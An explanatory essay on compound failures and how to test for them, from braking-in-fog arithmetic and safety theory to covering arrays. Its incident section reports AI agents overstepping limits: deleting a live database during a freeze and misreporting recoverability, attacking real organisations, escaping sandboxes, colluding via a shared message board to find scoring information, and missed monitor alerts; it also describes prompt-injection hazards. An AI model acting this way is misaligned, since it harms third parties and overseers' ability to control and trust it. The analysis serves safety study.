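# Failures caused by unsafe agent behaviour and a poor environment together, and how to search for them

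## What makes a failure compound

A compound failure happens when an agent acts unsafely in an environment where the unsafe act does harm. Neither the act nor the environment causes the failure alone. For example, hard braking seldom causes a crash on a clear road, and fog seldom causes one when everyone brakes gently, but hard braking in fog can. The agent may be a driver, a factory worker, a robot, or an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools such as email or payment services. Compound failures are hard to test for because the act and the environment each look harmless when testers examine them separately.

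The system under test is the controller, robot or AI agent whose safety is in question. The environment configuration is the settings that a tester fixes before a run starts, such as weather, layout and starting positions for a car, or permissions, installed tools and stored records for an AI agent. The baseline is the ordinary behaviour and ordinary environment against which the tester judges every change. The tester must also decide beforehand what counts as a failure, and it should be a harm, such as a collision or a duplicate payment. If the unsafe act itself counts as the failure, it is a failure in any environment, so no failure can be compound.

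*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, makes a similar distinction. It uses "risk factor" for a condition of a deployment that makes failure more likely without being a failure, and notes that an organisation can have a risk factor and still deploy successfully. A poor environment is a risk factor in this sense. It can stay in place for a long time before unsafe agent behaviour combines with it to cause a failure.

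### The two-by-two test

The agent's behaviour can be ordinary (b0) or unsafe (b1), and the environment can be ordinary (e0) or poor (e1), which gives four combinations. A failure is compound if the run fails at (b1, e1) and at none of the other three. Running all four is the two-by-two test.

Each of the three clean runs rules out a different explanation for the crash at (b1, e1). If the baseline run (b0, e0) also fails, the system cannot do the task even under baseline conditions. If (b1, e0) fails, the behaviour is enough to cause a failure on its own, and if (b0, e1) fails, the environment is. A tester who has seen only the crash at (b1, e1) cannot tell what caused it.

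*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) applies the same logic to more than two factors. Its benchmark, BACKDROP, takes 618 tasks from a simulated world of nine apps and places up to four hazards around each task: a request from someone other than the user to change the task, a malicious instruction hidden in a record, a prompt to make changes in an app outside the task, and a server error that leaves the result of an action unclear. Every task runs in a clean "twin" world, in worlds with one hazard each, and in a world with all the hazards together. Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% in the clean worlds to 31.3% in the combined ones.

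For each type of failure in the combined world, Lia and Dipta check which hazards also trigger it on their own. If exactly one does, they attribute the failure to that hazard. If several do, they attribute it to none of them. If none do, they report a hazard interaction, which is close to a compound failure as defined here. With four hazards, this rule takes six runs, while testing every combination would take sixteen, but it does not distinguish an interaction that needs two of the hazards from one that needs all four. The rule also does not use the clean twin, whereas the two-by-two test requires the baseline run to succeed.

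### Braking in fog

Two cars travel at 20 m/s, 20 m apart. The leader brakes to a stop, either gently at 4 m/s² or hard at 8 m/s². The follower is the system under test. It always brakes at 8 m/s², after a reaction time of 0.5 s in clear air or 1.5 s in fog. A car that brakes at rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the leader travels 50 m if it brakes gently and 25 m if it brakes hard. The follower travels 10 m in clear air or 30 m in fog before it reacts, then another 25 m while braking. The final gap is 20 m plus the leader's distance minus the follower's total distance.

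| | Leader brakes gently (b0) | Leader brakes hard (b1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (e0) | 35 m | 10 m |
| Fog (e1) | 15 m | −10 m, a crash |

In the three clean runs, the cars never come closer than 19 m, 10 m and 11 m respectively. In the fourth run, the follower hits the leader after about 2.4 s, at a closing speed of 12 m/s. The figure of −10 m means that the follower would have needed another 10 m of road. The crash is compound because only the last combination fails.

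The gap is a safety margin, a measure of how far a run stayed from failure. Hard braking reduces it by 25 m both in clear air (from 35 to 10) and in fog (from 15 to −10). Fog reduces it by 20 m whichever way the leader brakes. The interaction contrast is the usual measure of whether two effects do more than add up. It is the value with both changes, minus the two values with one change each, plus the value with neither. Here it is −10 − 10 − 15 + 35 = 0, so the effects simply add.

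The failure is still compound, because failure occurs when a threshold is crossed. The baseline has a margin of 35 m. Either change alone uses less than that, but together they use 45 m. The physics does not have to change when both causes are present. Any system with a finite margin will have compound failures if two separate changes each fit inside the margin but their sum does not, and this condition is easily met.

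Whether effects add also depends on the margin the tester picks. If the tester uses the smallest gap during the run instead of the final gap, the contrast becomes −10 − 10 − 11 + 19 = −12. The combination now looks 12 m worse than the two separate effects added together, although the cars' behaviour has not changed. The crash is compound on either measure.

In some systems, two factors together cause more harm than the sum of their separate effects. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) used a simple walking task to test a robot controller trained by trial and error under four conditions: a sensor failure (such as hidden joint angles), a change in its surroundings or body (such as a slower actuator response or a heavier torso), both, or neither. The controller tolerated each stress alone, but its forward speed collapsed under both. Although losses beyond the additive prediction were infrequent,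 they exceeded 20% of baseline performance in the worst cases and reached 52% in one configuration. Neither factor is unsafe behaviour by an agent, so the experiment is evidence about how stresses combine more than about compound failure in the strict sense.

### When the outcome is partly luck

Few real systems give the same result every time. A language model may follow a bad instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) writes the outcome as a function of the initial conditions and a random term Z, where an outcome of 1 means a catastrophic failure and 0 means anything else. The tester chooses the initial conditions but can only sample Z.

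The four outcomes then become four failure rates. Let p11 be the rate with unsafe behaviour in the poor environment, p10 the rate with unsafe behaviour alone, p01 the rate with the poor environment alone and p00 the baseline rate. The interaction contrast is

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00.

Suppose that 1% of runs fail at baseline, 4% with unsafe behaviour alone, 6% with the poor environment alone, and 50% with both. If the effects were additive, the combined rate would be 9%. The contrast is 0.50 − 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.41, and most of the failures in runs with both causes needed both. In the deterministic fog example, the contrast on failures is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, although the contrast on the final gap is zero.

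Suppose a simulator can replay the same random draw in all four combinations, and making conditions worse never rescues a run. A draw that fails only when both changes are present then adds 1 to the contrast. A draw that fails with either change alone adds 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and every other possible draw adds nothing. The contrast is therefore the share of compound draws minus the share of draws in which either cause would have been enough. A positive contrast shows that compound failures exist and gives a minimum for how common they are. A contrast of zero does not rule them out, since the two kinds of draw may cancel. If worse conditions sometimes do rescue a run, even a positive contrast can mislead, because a draw that fails only at the baseline also adds 1. For these reasons, it is better to look at the four failure rates before the contrast.

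Lia and Dipta's attribution rule uses only one attempt per world, so chance can look like an interaction. If a type of failure occurs in 30% of runs regardless of what the world contains, it will appear in the combined run and in none of the four single-hazard runs about 7% of the time (0.3 × 0.7⁴), and the rule will wrongly classify it as an interaction. Running each combination several times remedies this but multiplies the number of runs the test needs.

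### Whose behaviour is unsafe

So far b1 has meant hard braking by the leader. The leader is an adversarial agent, meaning an actor other than the system under test that the tester controls to provoke a failure. The tester can set the leader's behaviour as freely as the weather, and can therefore fill all four cells of the test. A compound failure then points to a weakness in how the system under test handles another actor's bad behaviour in poor conditions.

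"Unsafe agent behaviour" can also mean the behaviour of the system under test. In one BACKDROP case, an AI agent makes a change through an app and gets back a generic server error, which is the same whether or not the change went through. An unsafe agent repeats the action without checking, which is harmless if the first attempt failed but may duplicate the effect if it went through. A careful agent checks first and avoids harm in either case. If the baseline is a careful agent and a failed first attempt, the duplicate is a compound failure. Lia and Dipta flag the unchecked repeat as a fault even when nothing happens twice. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch bad habits, but under a definition based on harm, only the duplicate counts.

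The tester cannot set b1 directly here, but can provoke the behaviour, for instance by planting a message that invites it. In one BACKDROP task, the user asks for a payment password to be changed to one they picked, and an email from a friend asks for a different one. The models failed an average of 42.2% of the tasks containing requests of this kind, from people with no authority over the task. But the message is part of the environment configuration, and whether the agent obeys it is a result of the run. If the agent misbehaves only when the message is present, the cell for unsafe behaviour in an ordinary environment stays empty, and the tester cannot tell whether that behaviour would have done harm there.

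The alternative is to replace the system under test, wholly or for a few steps, with a script that performs the unsafe action. This fills the empty cell and shows what would happen if the agent acted this way, but not how often the real agent would do so. A complete case needs both kinds of evidence, and a tester who has only one should say which.

### Hard cases

A task that no agent could complete fails in all four runs, so the baseline run exposes it. If the task is impossible only when the unsafe behaviour and the poor environment are combined, the four outcomes match the pattern of a compound failure even though the system could not have avoided failing. Testers need a separate check for that case.

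An adversarial agent can also behave so extremely that it causes a failure even in a good environment. If the leader in the fog example brakes harder than about 13.3 m/s², which is beyond what ordinary road cars can do, the follower hits it in clear air too, and the failure has one cause. In fog, the follower hits any leader that brakes harder than about 5.7 m/s², so the compound failures lie between 5.7 and 13.3 m/s². The environment has a similar range. With gentle and hard braking as before, the crash is compound for reaction times between 1.0 s and roughly 2.2 s, and beyond that even a gentle stop ends in a collision. A search that rewards only severity will tend to exceed the upper limits of these ranges and find crashes that reveal little about how the two causes combine.

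Chains of successive faults are harder to classify. Heinrich, in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, describes a worker who removes the guard from the gears of a lathe, against instructions, and gets hurt. The lathe had its guard when the run began, so the exposed gears were a result of the worker's own behaviour. The run fails at (b1, e0) and is not compound, because one change from the baseline was enough to cause both the exposed gears and the injury. Now suppose that the night shift left the guard off, and a worker on the day shift reached across the gears, a bad habit that the guard had always made harmless. The exposed gears now belong to the environment configuration, and the same injury is compound. The classification depends on how many separate changes from the baseline were needed to start the chain, not on how many steps the chain has. The number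 of changes depends partly on when the tester takes the run to begin.

Whether a failure counts as compound also depends on the baseline. On a coast road where fog is normal, e0 includes fog, so hard braking alone causes the crash, and a failure that would be compound inland has a single cause. Lia and Dipta argue that AI agents should face worlds that are not fully trustworthy, because real worlds are not, even when nobody is attacking. On that view, a stray email from a friend belongs in the ordinary environment, and an agent that obeys it has failed without any unusual surroundings. No baseline is neutral, so the best a tester can do is to base it on the conditions the system will meet on most days and publish it with the result.

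### Unsafe acts, normal accidents and layers of defence

The pairing of an unsafe act with an unsafe condition is about a century old. Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931, and the book shaped workplace safety for decades. It pictures an accident as a row of five dominoes. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* gives the third as "unsafe act or mechanical or physical hazard", so the model treats the act and the hazard as alternatives. From about 75,000 cases, Heinrich concluded that unsafe acts caused 88% of accidents, that unsafe conditions caused 10%, and that the other 2% could not be prevented.

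The main objection to Heinrich's figures is that his method could not record compound accidents, however common they were. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, quotes the coding rule from the later editions of Heinrich's book, which charged each accident either to a person or to a mechanical condition, never to both. Manuele contrasts Heinrich's figures with a study of 91,773 cases reported in Pennsylvania in 1953, which allowed for several causes per case. Hazardous conditions contributed to 92% of the nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts to 93%, so at least 85% involved both. For deaths, the figures were 94% and 97%, so at least 91% involved both.

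These counts show that both factors were present, but they do not prove that the accidents were compound, because an accident record does not show what would have happened if either factor, or both, had been absent. The counts do make it hard to defend an accident form with room for only one cause. Manuele himself prefers a rule associated with the quality engineer W. Edwards Deming, that 85% of problems lie in the system and 15% with the worker. For compound failures, this rule has the same defect as Heinrich's ratio. If an accident needs both causes, removing either one prevents it entirely, so the accident cannot be divided between them in shares that sum to 100%.

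The sociologist Charles Perrow took up the subject after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are "normal" in some technologies because small failures combine in ways that nobody foresees. Systems are prone to this when they have interactive complexity, meaning that their parts can affect one another in unplanned ways, and tight coupling, meaning that a change in one part quickly reaches others. *Normal Accidents* treats these as separate variables. A dam is tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A short commentary, *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, corrects this account by pointing out that complexity and coupling are states, and a state does not produce an accident by itself. Events cause other events, given a certain state. In roughly the same way, an agent's behaviour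 consists of events, and the environment's configuration is the state in which they occur.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that Perrow is too pessimistic in claiming that nobody can foresee such accidents. If he were right, looking for them in advance would be of little use. They note that the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, and they grant that it can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But they say designers can also remove hazards, loosen the coupling between parts or simplify the system, and hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accident without predicting each one. Their objection seems sound. They also point out that accidents can happen when every component works as designed, as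 in the fog example, where nothing on either car is broken.

Most safety professionals now use the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents. A system has several layers of defence, each with holes like a slice of Swiss cheese, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which are errors and violations by people on the front line, from latent failures, such as poor design or missing maintenance, which can lie dormant for years until an active failure combines with them. This combination is close to the compound failure as defined here, with the latent failure in the place of e1.

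Holes in two defences are more likely to line up when they share a cause. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* has holes opening and closing at random, so that an alignment is bad luck, but in a fatal accident that Manuele describes, both holes came from a management that tolerated risk. A plant produced a colourless, odourless toxic gas in an enclosed area. Management declined to replace a failing detection and alarm system and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Workers were supposed to test for gas before going in, but supervisors let them skip the test. One day the alarm failed, gas built up, and a worker who went in without testing died. Either a working alarm or the test would probably have saved him. Two independent holes that are each open on one day in a hundred coincide on about one day in ten thousand, but if the same decisions open both, they can coincide on nearly one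 day in a hundred.

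## Real incidents in which an AI agent met a badly configured environment

Testers often run the same task many times with several models and keep the transcripts, so records of AI agents can show what happens when one cause is removed better than most accident records can. Most of the well-documented cases happened in the summer of 2026 during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a company or institute measures how well a model can break into computers. The harm to look for in these cases is unauthorised access to somebody's real systems or the loss of real data.

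### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin restored it.

The agent acted unsafely by running a destructive command during a freeze. The environment was poor because an agent doing development work could write to the production database, which holds real data. Lemkin had worked with the same set-up for days without losing the database, which is rough evidence that the environment alone did not cause the loss. Nobody ran the same command against a separate test copy, but it could hardly have touched real records there. The deletion is therefore a compound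 failure, although the outcome for one of the four combinations of behaviour and environment, the unsafe command in a good environment, is inferred.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was starting to separate development and production databases automatically, and was working on a mode in which the agent plans without changing anything. The separation would have saved the data even if the agent had behaved the same way.

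### Models that believed they were offline

On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. It describes the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines, which an outside firm provided, did have internet access, and neither company knew. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation.

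In these tests, the unsafe act is nearly the same as the assigned task. Exploiting a weak password in a sealed test is part of the exercise and harms nobody, so there is plenty of evidence that the act is harmless in a good environment. But because the act and the task are so close, it is hard to decide what counts as ordinary behaviour. If an agent ordinarily attacks whatever the machine can reach, the open connection was enough to cause the harm, and the failure has a single cause. If an agent ordinarily stops at signs that a target is real, the failure may be compound.

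The three incidents come out differently on the second baseline:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. A more careful agent would have done less harm, but whether it would have done none depends on how much the model had taken by the time it recognised this.
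- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing it would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. The doubt came before the act, so a careful agent could have avoided the harm entirely. This is the clearest compound failure of the three.
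- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped. Since the break-in came first, stopping on recognition did not prevent it, and the open connection looks sufficient by itself. The incident is compound only on a stricter baseline, such as an agent that never scans thousands of unknown addresses for a substitute target.

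The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have obtained internet access. There is no count of the runs in which the connection was open and the model left real systems alone, so six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not a failure rate for the faulty environment. The six runs were also not the full total. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that a later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found a fourth incident with the same misconfiguration, in which a January 2026 version of Claude Opus 4.6 harvested credentials from real systems.

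The outside firm was Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. According to EDRM (2026), Irregular also ran the environments involved in an incident disclosed by Meta and a separate one that OpenAI reported on 4 August. The three incidents are weaker evidence than unrelated ones would be, because the same habit in setting up test machines could have contributed to all of them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during tests of unreleased models.

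Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspect transcripts. It has since promised to monitor transcripts more widely and check vendors more strictly. It also plans more training on the behaviour Mythos 5 showed, which it considers less than ideal regardless of what the model believed about its environment.

### An open connection left on deliberately

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in an environment set up by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity filters, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI found 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs, including sending malicious files to people and using made-up identities to influence volunteers who maintain open-source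 software. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The other 112 runs are the best evidence in any of these cases of how agents ordinarily behave in a risky environment. AISI found no unsanctioned actions in them, even though the connection was open and the filters were off. Of the seven models, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, and the remaining five took none. If AISI had split the runs evenly, each model would have had about 17 runs, and Mythos 5 would have misbehaved in nine of its runs. The true split may be different, but the variation between models shows that the environment alone did not determine what the agents did.

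If a failure requires harm, however, this case was only a near miss. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm. It is also debatable whether the environment was poor, since the open connection was part of what AISI had chosen to test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Unlike any of AISI's agents, OpenAI's broke out of their sandboxes, the isolated virtual machines in which testers run agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular software weakness. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they exploited unknown flaws in an internal service for installing software, used that service as a shared message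 board, and reached the internet through it. They then compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were looking for information about how the test was scored so they could pass tasks they could not solve in the intended way.

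The case fits the definition of a compound failure only if something was wrong with the environment before the agents acted. The broken isolation does not qualify, because it was in place when the runs began and the agents themselves defeated it, like the lathe worker who takes the guard off. The software service did contain flaws from the start, but so does almost all large software, and a baseline without flaws would not describe any real system. A critic could reply that this service was already a known weak spot. Agents had taken administrator control of it in late June, and OpenAI had rebuilt it only days before the attack.

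Impossible tasks were another fault in the environment. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Impossible tasks mattered because they provoked the unsafe behaviour. On this reading, the failure is not compound, because an agent that behaved the same way on a solvable task would have done the same damage to Hugging Face.

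The strongest reason to call this incident a compound failure is the lack of oversight. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If the team had then stopped the runs, the same behaviour would not have harmed Hugging Face.

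It is uncertain whether the team would have stopped the agents. The technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using the software service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. An internal team had seen similar activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

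The OpenAI case is therefore compound only if the baseline includes working monitors and staff who act on the alerts. That is a reasonable standard for tests of this kind, but OpenAI's evaluations did not meet it at the time. If the baseline leaves these out, the agents' behaviour was enough to cause the harm. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", naming the impossible tasks and two aspects of the agents' behaviour, their persistence and the messages they sent that led other agents astray.

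OpenAI has since changed both the environment and the training. It is isolating test machines more strictly, and it now requires monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In training, OpenAI is rewarding models more for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and is teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

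### Configuration or conduct

Anthropic argues that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, and in an alignment failure the model itself behaves in ways its developers do not want. Anthropic had told its models to attack and had wrongly told them that they were offline. Test environments often contain realistic details, so a target that looked real was not clear evidence that it was real. The company thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as saying that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

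OpenAI's follow-up experiments also support the view that configuration matters. OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions OpenAI uses for customers. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in any of these incidents, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. They also show only that a better environment made the unsafe behaviour rarer, while the two-by-two test depends on whether the same behaviour would have been harmless in that environment.

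Others put more weight on how the models behaved. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope, but very rarely held back because of it. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, so refusal was possible in the same environment.

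Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, takes a milder view of the agent's motives. He said that it "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). He may be right, but an agent can behave unsafely without intending harm.

Neither explanation covers every case, though both are correct for a truly compound failure. The configuration explains most of the incident with Anthropic's research model, which stopped once it recognised that its target was real. It explains much less of what Opus 4.7 did after recognising the same thing, or of an attack in which agents broke through isolation that was meant to hold.

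The evidence is uneven across the combinations. The baseline needs no column below, since ordinary behaviour in a good environment is everyday operation.

| Incident | Ordinary behaviour, poor environment | Unsafe behaviour, good environment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Roughly observed: days of work without losing the database | Inferred: only a test copy at risk | Observed: live database deleted |
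| Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | Not counted | Observed routinely: attacks on fictional machines in sealed tests | Observed: six runs, three organisations |
| AISI, July 2026 | Observed: 112 runs | Inferred: no outside target within reach | Observed: 10 runs, no known harm |
| OpenAI, July 2026 (poor environment = no monitors) | Observed: some agents refused to join | Inferred: harmless only if staff act on alerts | Observed: about 700 agents joined the attack |

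For the Anthropic case, a useful experiment would run one model repeatedly in one scenario with a realistic imitation of the internet, varying whether the connection is open and whether the prompt describes it truthfully. If the model has been told the connection is live and still attacks outside targets, its conduct is at fault. If the attacks stop, the false statement in the prompt was probably the main cause. Anthropic's three incidents do not separate these causes, because each involved a different model and a different scenario, and the company warns that they were not a controlled comparison. The experiment also has a weakness, since a model may behave differently if it suspects a simulation, and Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for one.

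The order of events in the existing transcripts would also help. If Opus 4.7 had already taken the credentials and data by the time it recognised that the system was real, stopping then would have prevented little harm. If it took most of them afterwards, its conduct accounts for most of the harm.

METR has listed what outside investigators would need to find root causes. According to The Decoder, the list includes the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar episodes. Wijk and colleagues had many of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but they could not run the main model, and the training was outside their remit. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and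 colleagues could not rule out that it misled them.

Unsafe behaviour can come from the environment in which a model was trained. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common as training went on, and that some of them earned rewards. METR suggests removing parts of the training data and measuring how the resulting behaviour changes. If models trained without the probing episodes left the infrastructure alone, the behaviour that later caused harm in the tests would probably have come from a fault in the training environment.

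## Why varying one factor at a time misses these failures

Testers often start from the baseline, change one factor, run the system, put that factor back and change the next one. This is one-factor-at-a-time testing. It is cheap, and a failed run shows at once which change was responsible. But it cannot find a compound failure:

1. A one-factor test differs from the baseline in at most one factor.
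2. A compound failure happens only when at least two factors differ from the baseline, one in the agent's behaviour and one in the environment.
3. So no one-factor test can produce a compound failure.

Running more one-factor tests does not help. A tester could try a hundred fog densities and a hundred braking rates, and repeat every run a thousand times, without ever testing hard braking in fog. Clean results are evidence that the combination is safe only if the tester assumes something about how the effects combine, because two systems can pass the same one-factor tests while only one of them crashes when both factors change. If outcomes are partly random, the tests estimate the failure rates p00, p10 and p01, but p11, the rate when both factors change, could still be anything from 0 to 1.

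Testing the parts of a system separately has a similar weakness. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that analysing AI agents individually cannot ensure that a system in which they interact is safe.

The argument depends on the choice of factors and baseline. A tester who defines a single factor, "bad night", that combines fog and nervous drivers can cause the crash by changing that factor alone, but this requires having already thought of the combination. A more general remedy is to repeat the one-factor tests from many baselines. If one baseline includes fog, adding hard braking is a single change, and the crash appears. This method can find compound failures because the tests as a whole vary several factors together.

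### What one-factor tests leave out

Suppose a tester has ten factors with four levels each, and one level of each factor is the baseline. One-factor testing takes one baseline run plus three runs for each factor, or 31 in all, out of 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. No practical method could run them all, so low coverage alone is not a fair criticism of one-factor testing. Its more important limitation is that it leaves out every combination in which two or more factors differ from the baseline.

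Ten factors with four levels each make 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 settings, for a total of 720. For each pair, the one-factor tests cover the setting with both factors at baseline and the six settings with one factor changed. They leave out the other nine, in which both factors have changed. Across all pairs, the tests miss 405 of the 720 settings, and every compound failure that needs just two factors occurs in one of those 405.

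*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against varying one factor at a time in sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input of a mathematical model affects its output. If each factor is scaled to run from −1 to 1, with the baseline at 0, the possible combinations of two factors fill a square, those of three fill a cube, and those of ten fill a ten-dimensional cube. A one-factor test moves along one axis from the centre, so all such tests lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube.

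The share of the cube inside the ball shrinks quickly as the number of factors grows. *Box in ball in box in high dimension* (Cook, 2021) gives the formulas. A ball of radius r in n dimensions has volume r^n π^(n/2) / Γ((n+2)/2), and the cube around it has volume (2r)^n. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and Γ((n+2)/2) is 5! = 120 when n = 10. The ball therefore takes up 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 52% in three, and π^5 / (120 × 2^10), or about 0.25%, in ten.

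In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), Saltelli summarises this argument and concludes that varying one factor at a time in a ten-factor model leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. He reports that apparently 96 out of 100 sensitivity analyses had this kind of flaw in 2014. He grants that one-factor results are good if the model is linear, meaning that the effects of its inputs add up. His example of a nonlinear model is a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for particular combinations of inputs.

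The 0.25% figure is a poor measure of coverage. One-factor tests lie only on ten lines through the ball. If two factors each move 0.6 of the way to their limits, the combination is 0.85 from the centre, which is inside the ball, but no one-factor test reaches it. Any finite set of tests also has zero volume, even 31 tests spread evenly through the cube. The geometry does show that one-factor tests cluster near the baseline. The argument from premises is the stronger objection to one-factor testing, and it applies with two factors as much as with ten.

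### Waiting for a coincidence

A tester could instead run the system under conditions drawn at random from ordinary use and wait for the two causes to coincide. If the unsafe behaviour and the poor environment each occur in 1% of runs, independently, they coincide in one run in 10,000 on average. The chance of seeing no coincidence in n runs is 0.9999^n, which falls to 5% at n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000. At one minute per run, that takes about three weeks.

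Finding the failure takes more runs if the combination does not always cause it. If it does so half the time, testers need about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the failure instead always follows but needs a third independent condition that occurs 1% of the time, they need about three million. A widely used system completes that many runs much faster than a test laboratory. At a million runs a day, the original two conditions would occur together about 100 times daily.

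Far fewer runs are needed if the two causes share a source, like the failed alarm and the skipped gas test in Manuele's example. If the two causes always occurred together, about 300 runs would be enough.

Random testing is also much quicker if the tester draws every level equally often instead of copying real life. With four levels per factor, any given setting of two factors then appears in one run out of 16 on average, and 47 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it. Seeing all 720 two-factor settings of ten such factors takes longer, because the last few may not turn up for a long time. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the number at 145 random tests. If the tester chooses the tests to cover all 720 settings, 30 are enough, one fewer than one-factor testing takes.

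### Covering arrays

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of levels for any t factors appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength, and strength 2 gives pairwise testing. Using covering arrays to choose tests is called combinatorial testing.

The 2010 guide contains an array, small enough to check by eye, for three on-off switches. The version below applies it to a coding agent with database access. The agent's command is ordinary or destructive, the database is a test copy or live, and a backup exists or does not.

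| Test | Command | Database | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | Test copy | Yes |
| 2 | Ordinary | Live | No |
| 3 | Destructive | Test copy | No |
| 4 | Destructive | Live | Yes |

Any two columns of the array contain all four combinations of their levels. The array takes four tests, while running every combination takes eight. One-factor testing also takes four tests. It runs the baseline in test 1, then tries the destructive command, the live database and the missing backup each on its own, so it never runs a destructive command on a live database. Test 4 of the array does, so it finds the deletion.

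If the harm is permanent data loss, the failure requires all three changes, and the pairwise array misses it too. Catching every failure that requires three changes takes an array of strength 3, which for three factors means testing all eight combinations.

The savings are much larger with more factors. For ten factors with four levels, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei compare the size of a covering array with the number of random tests that gives the same full coverage:

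| Coverage | Covering array | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 30 | 145 |
| Every triple | 151 | 914 |
| Every set of four | 657 | 2,256 |

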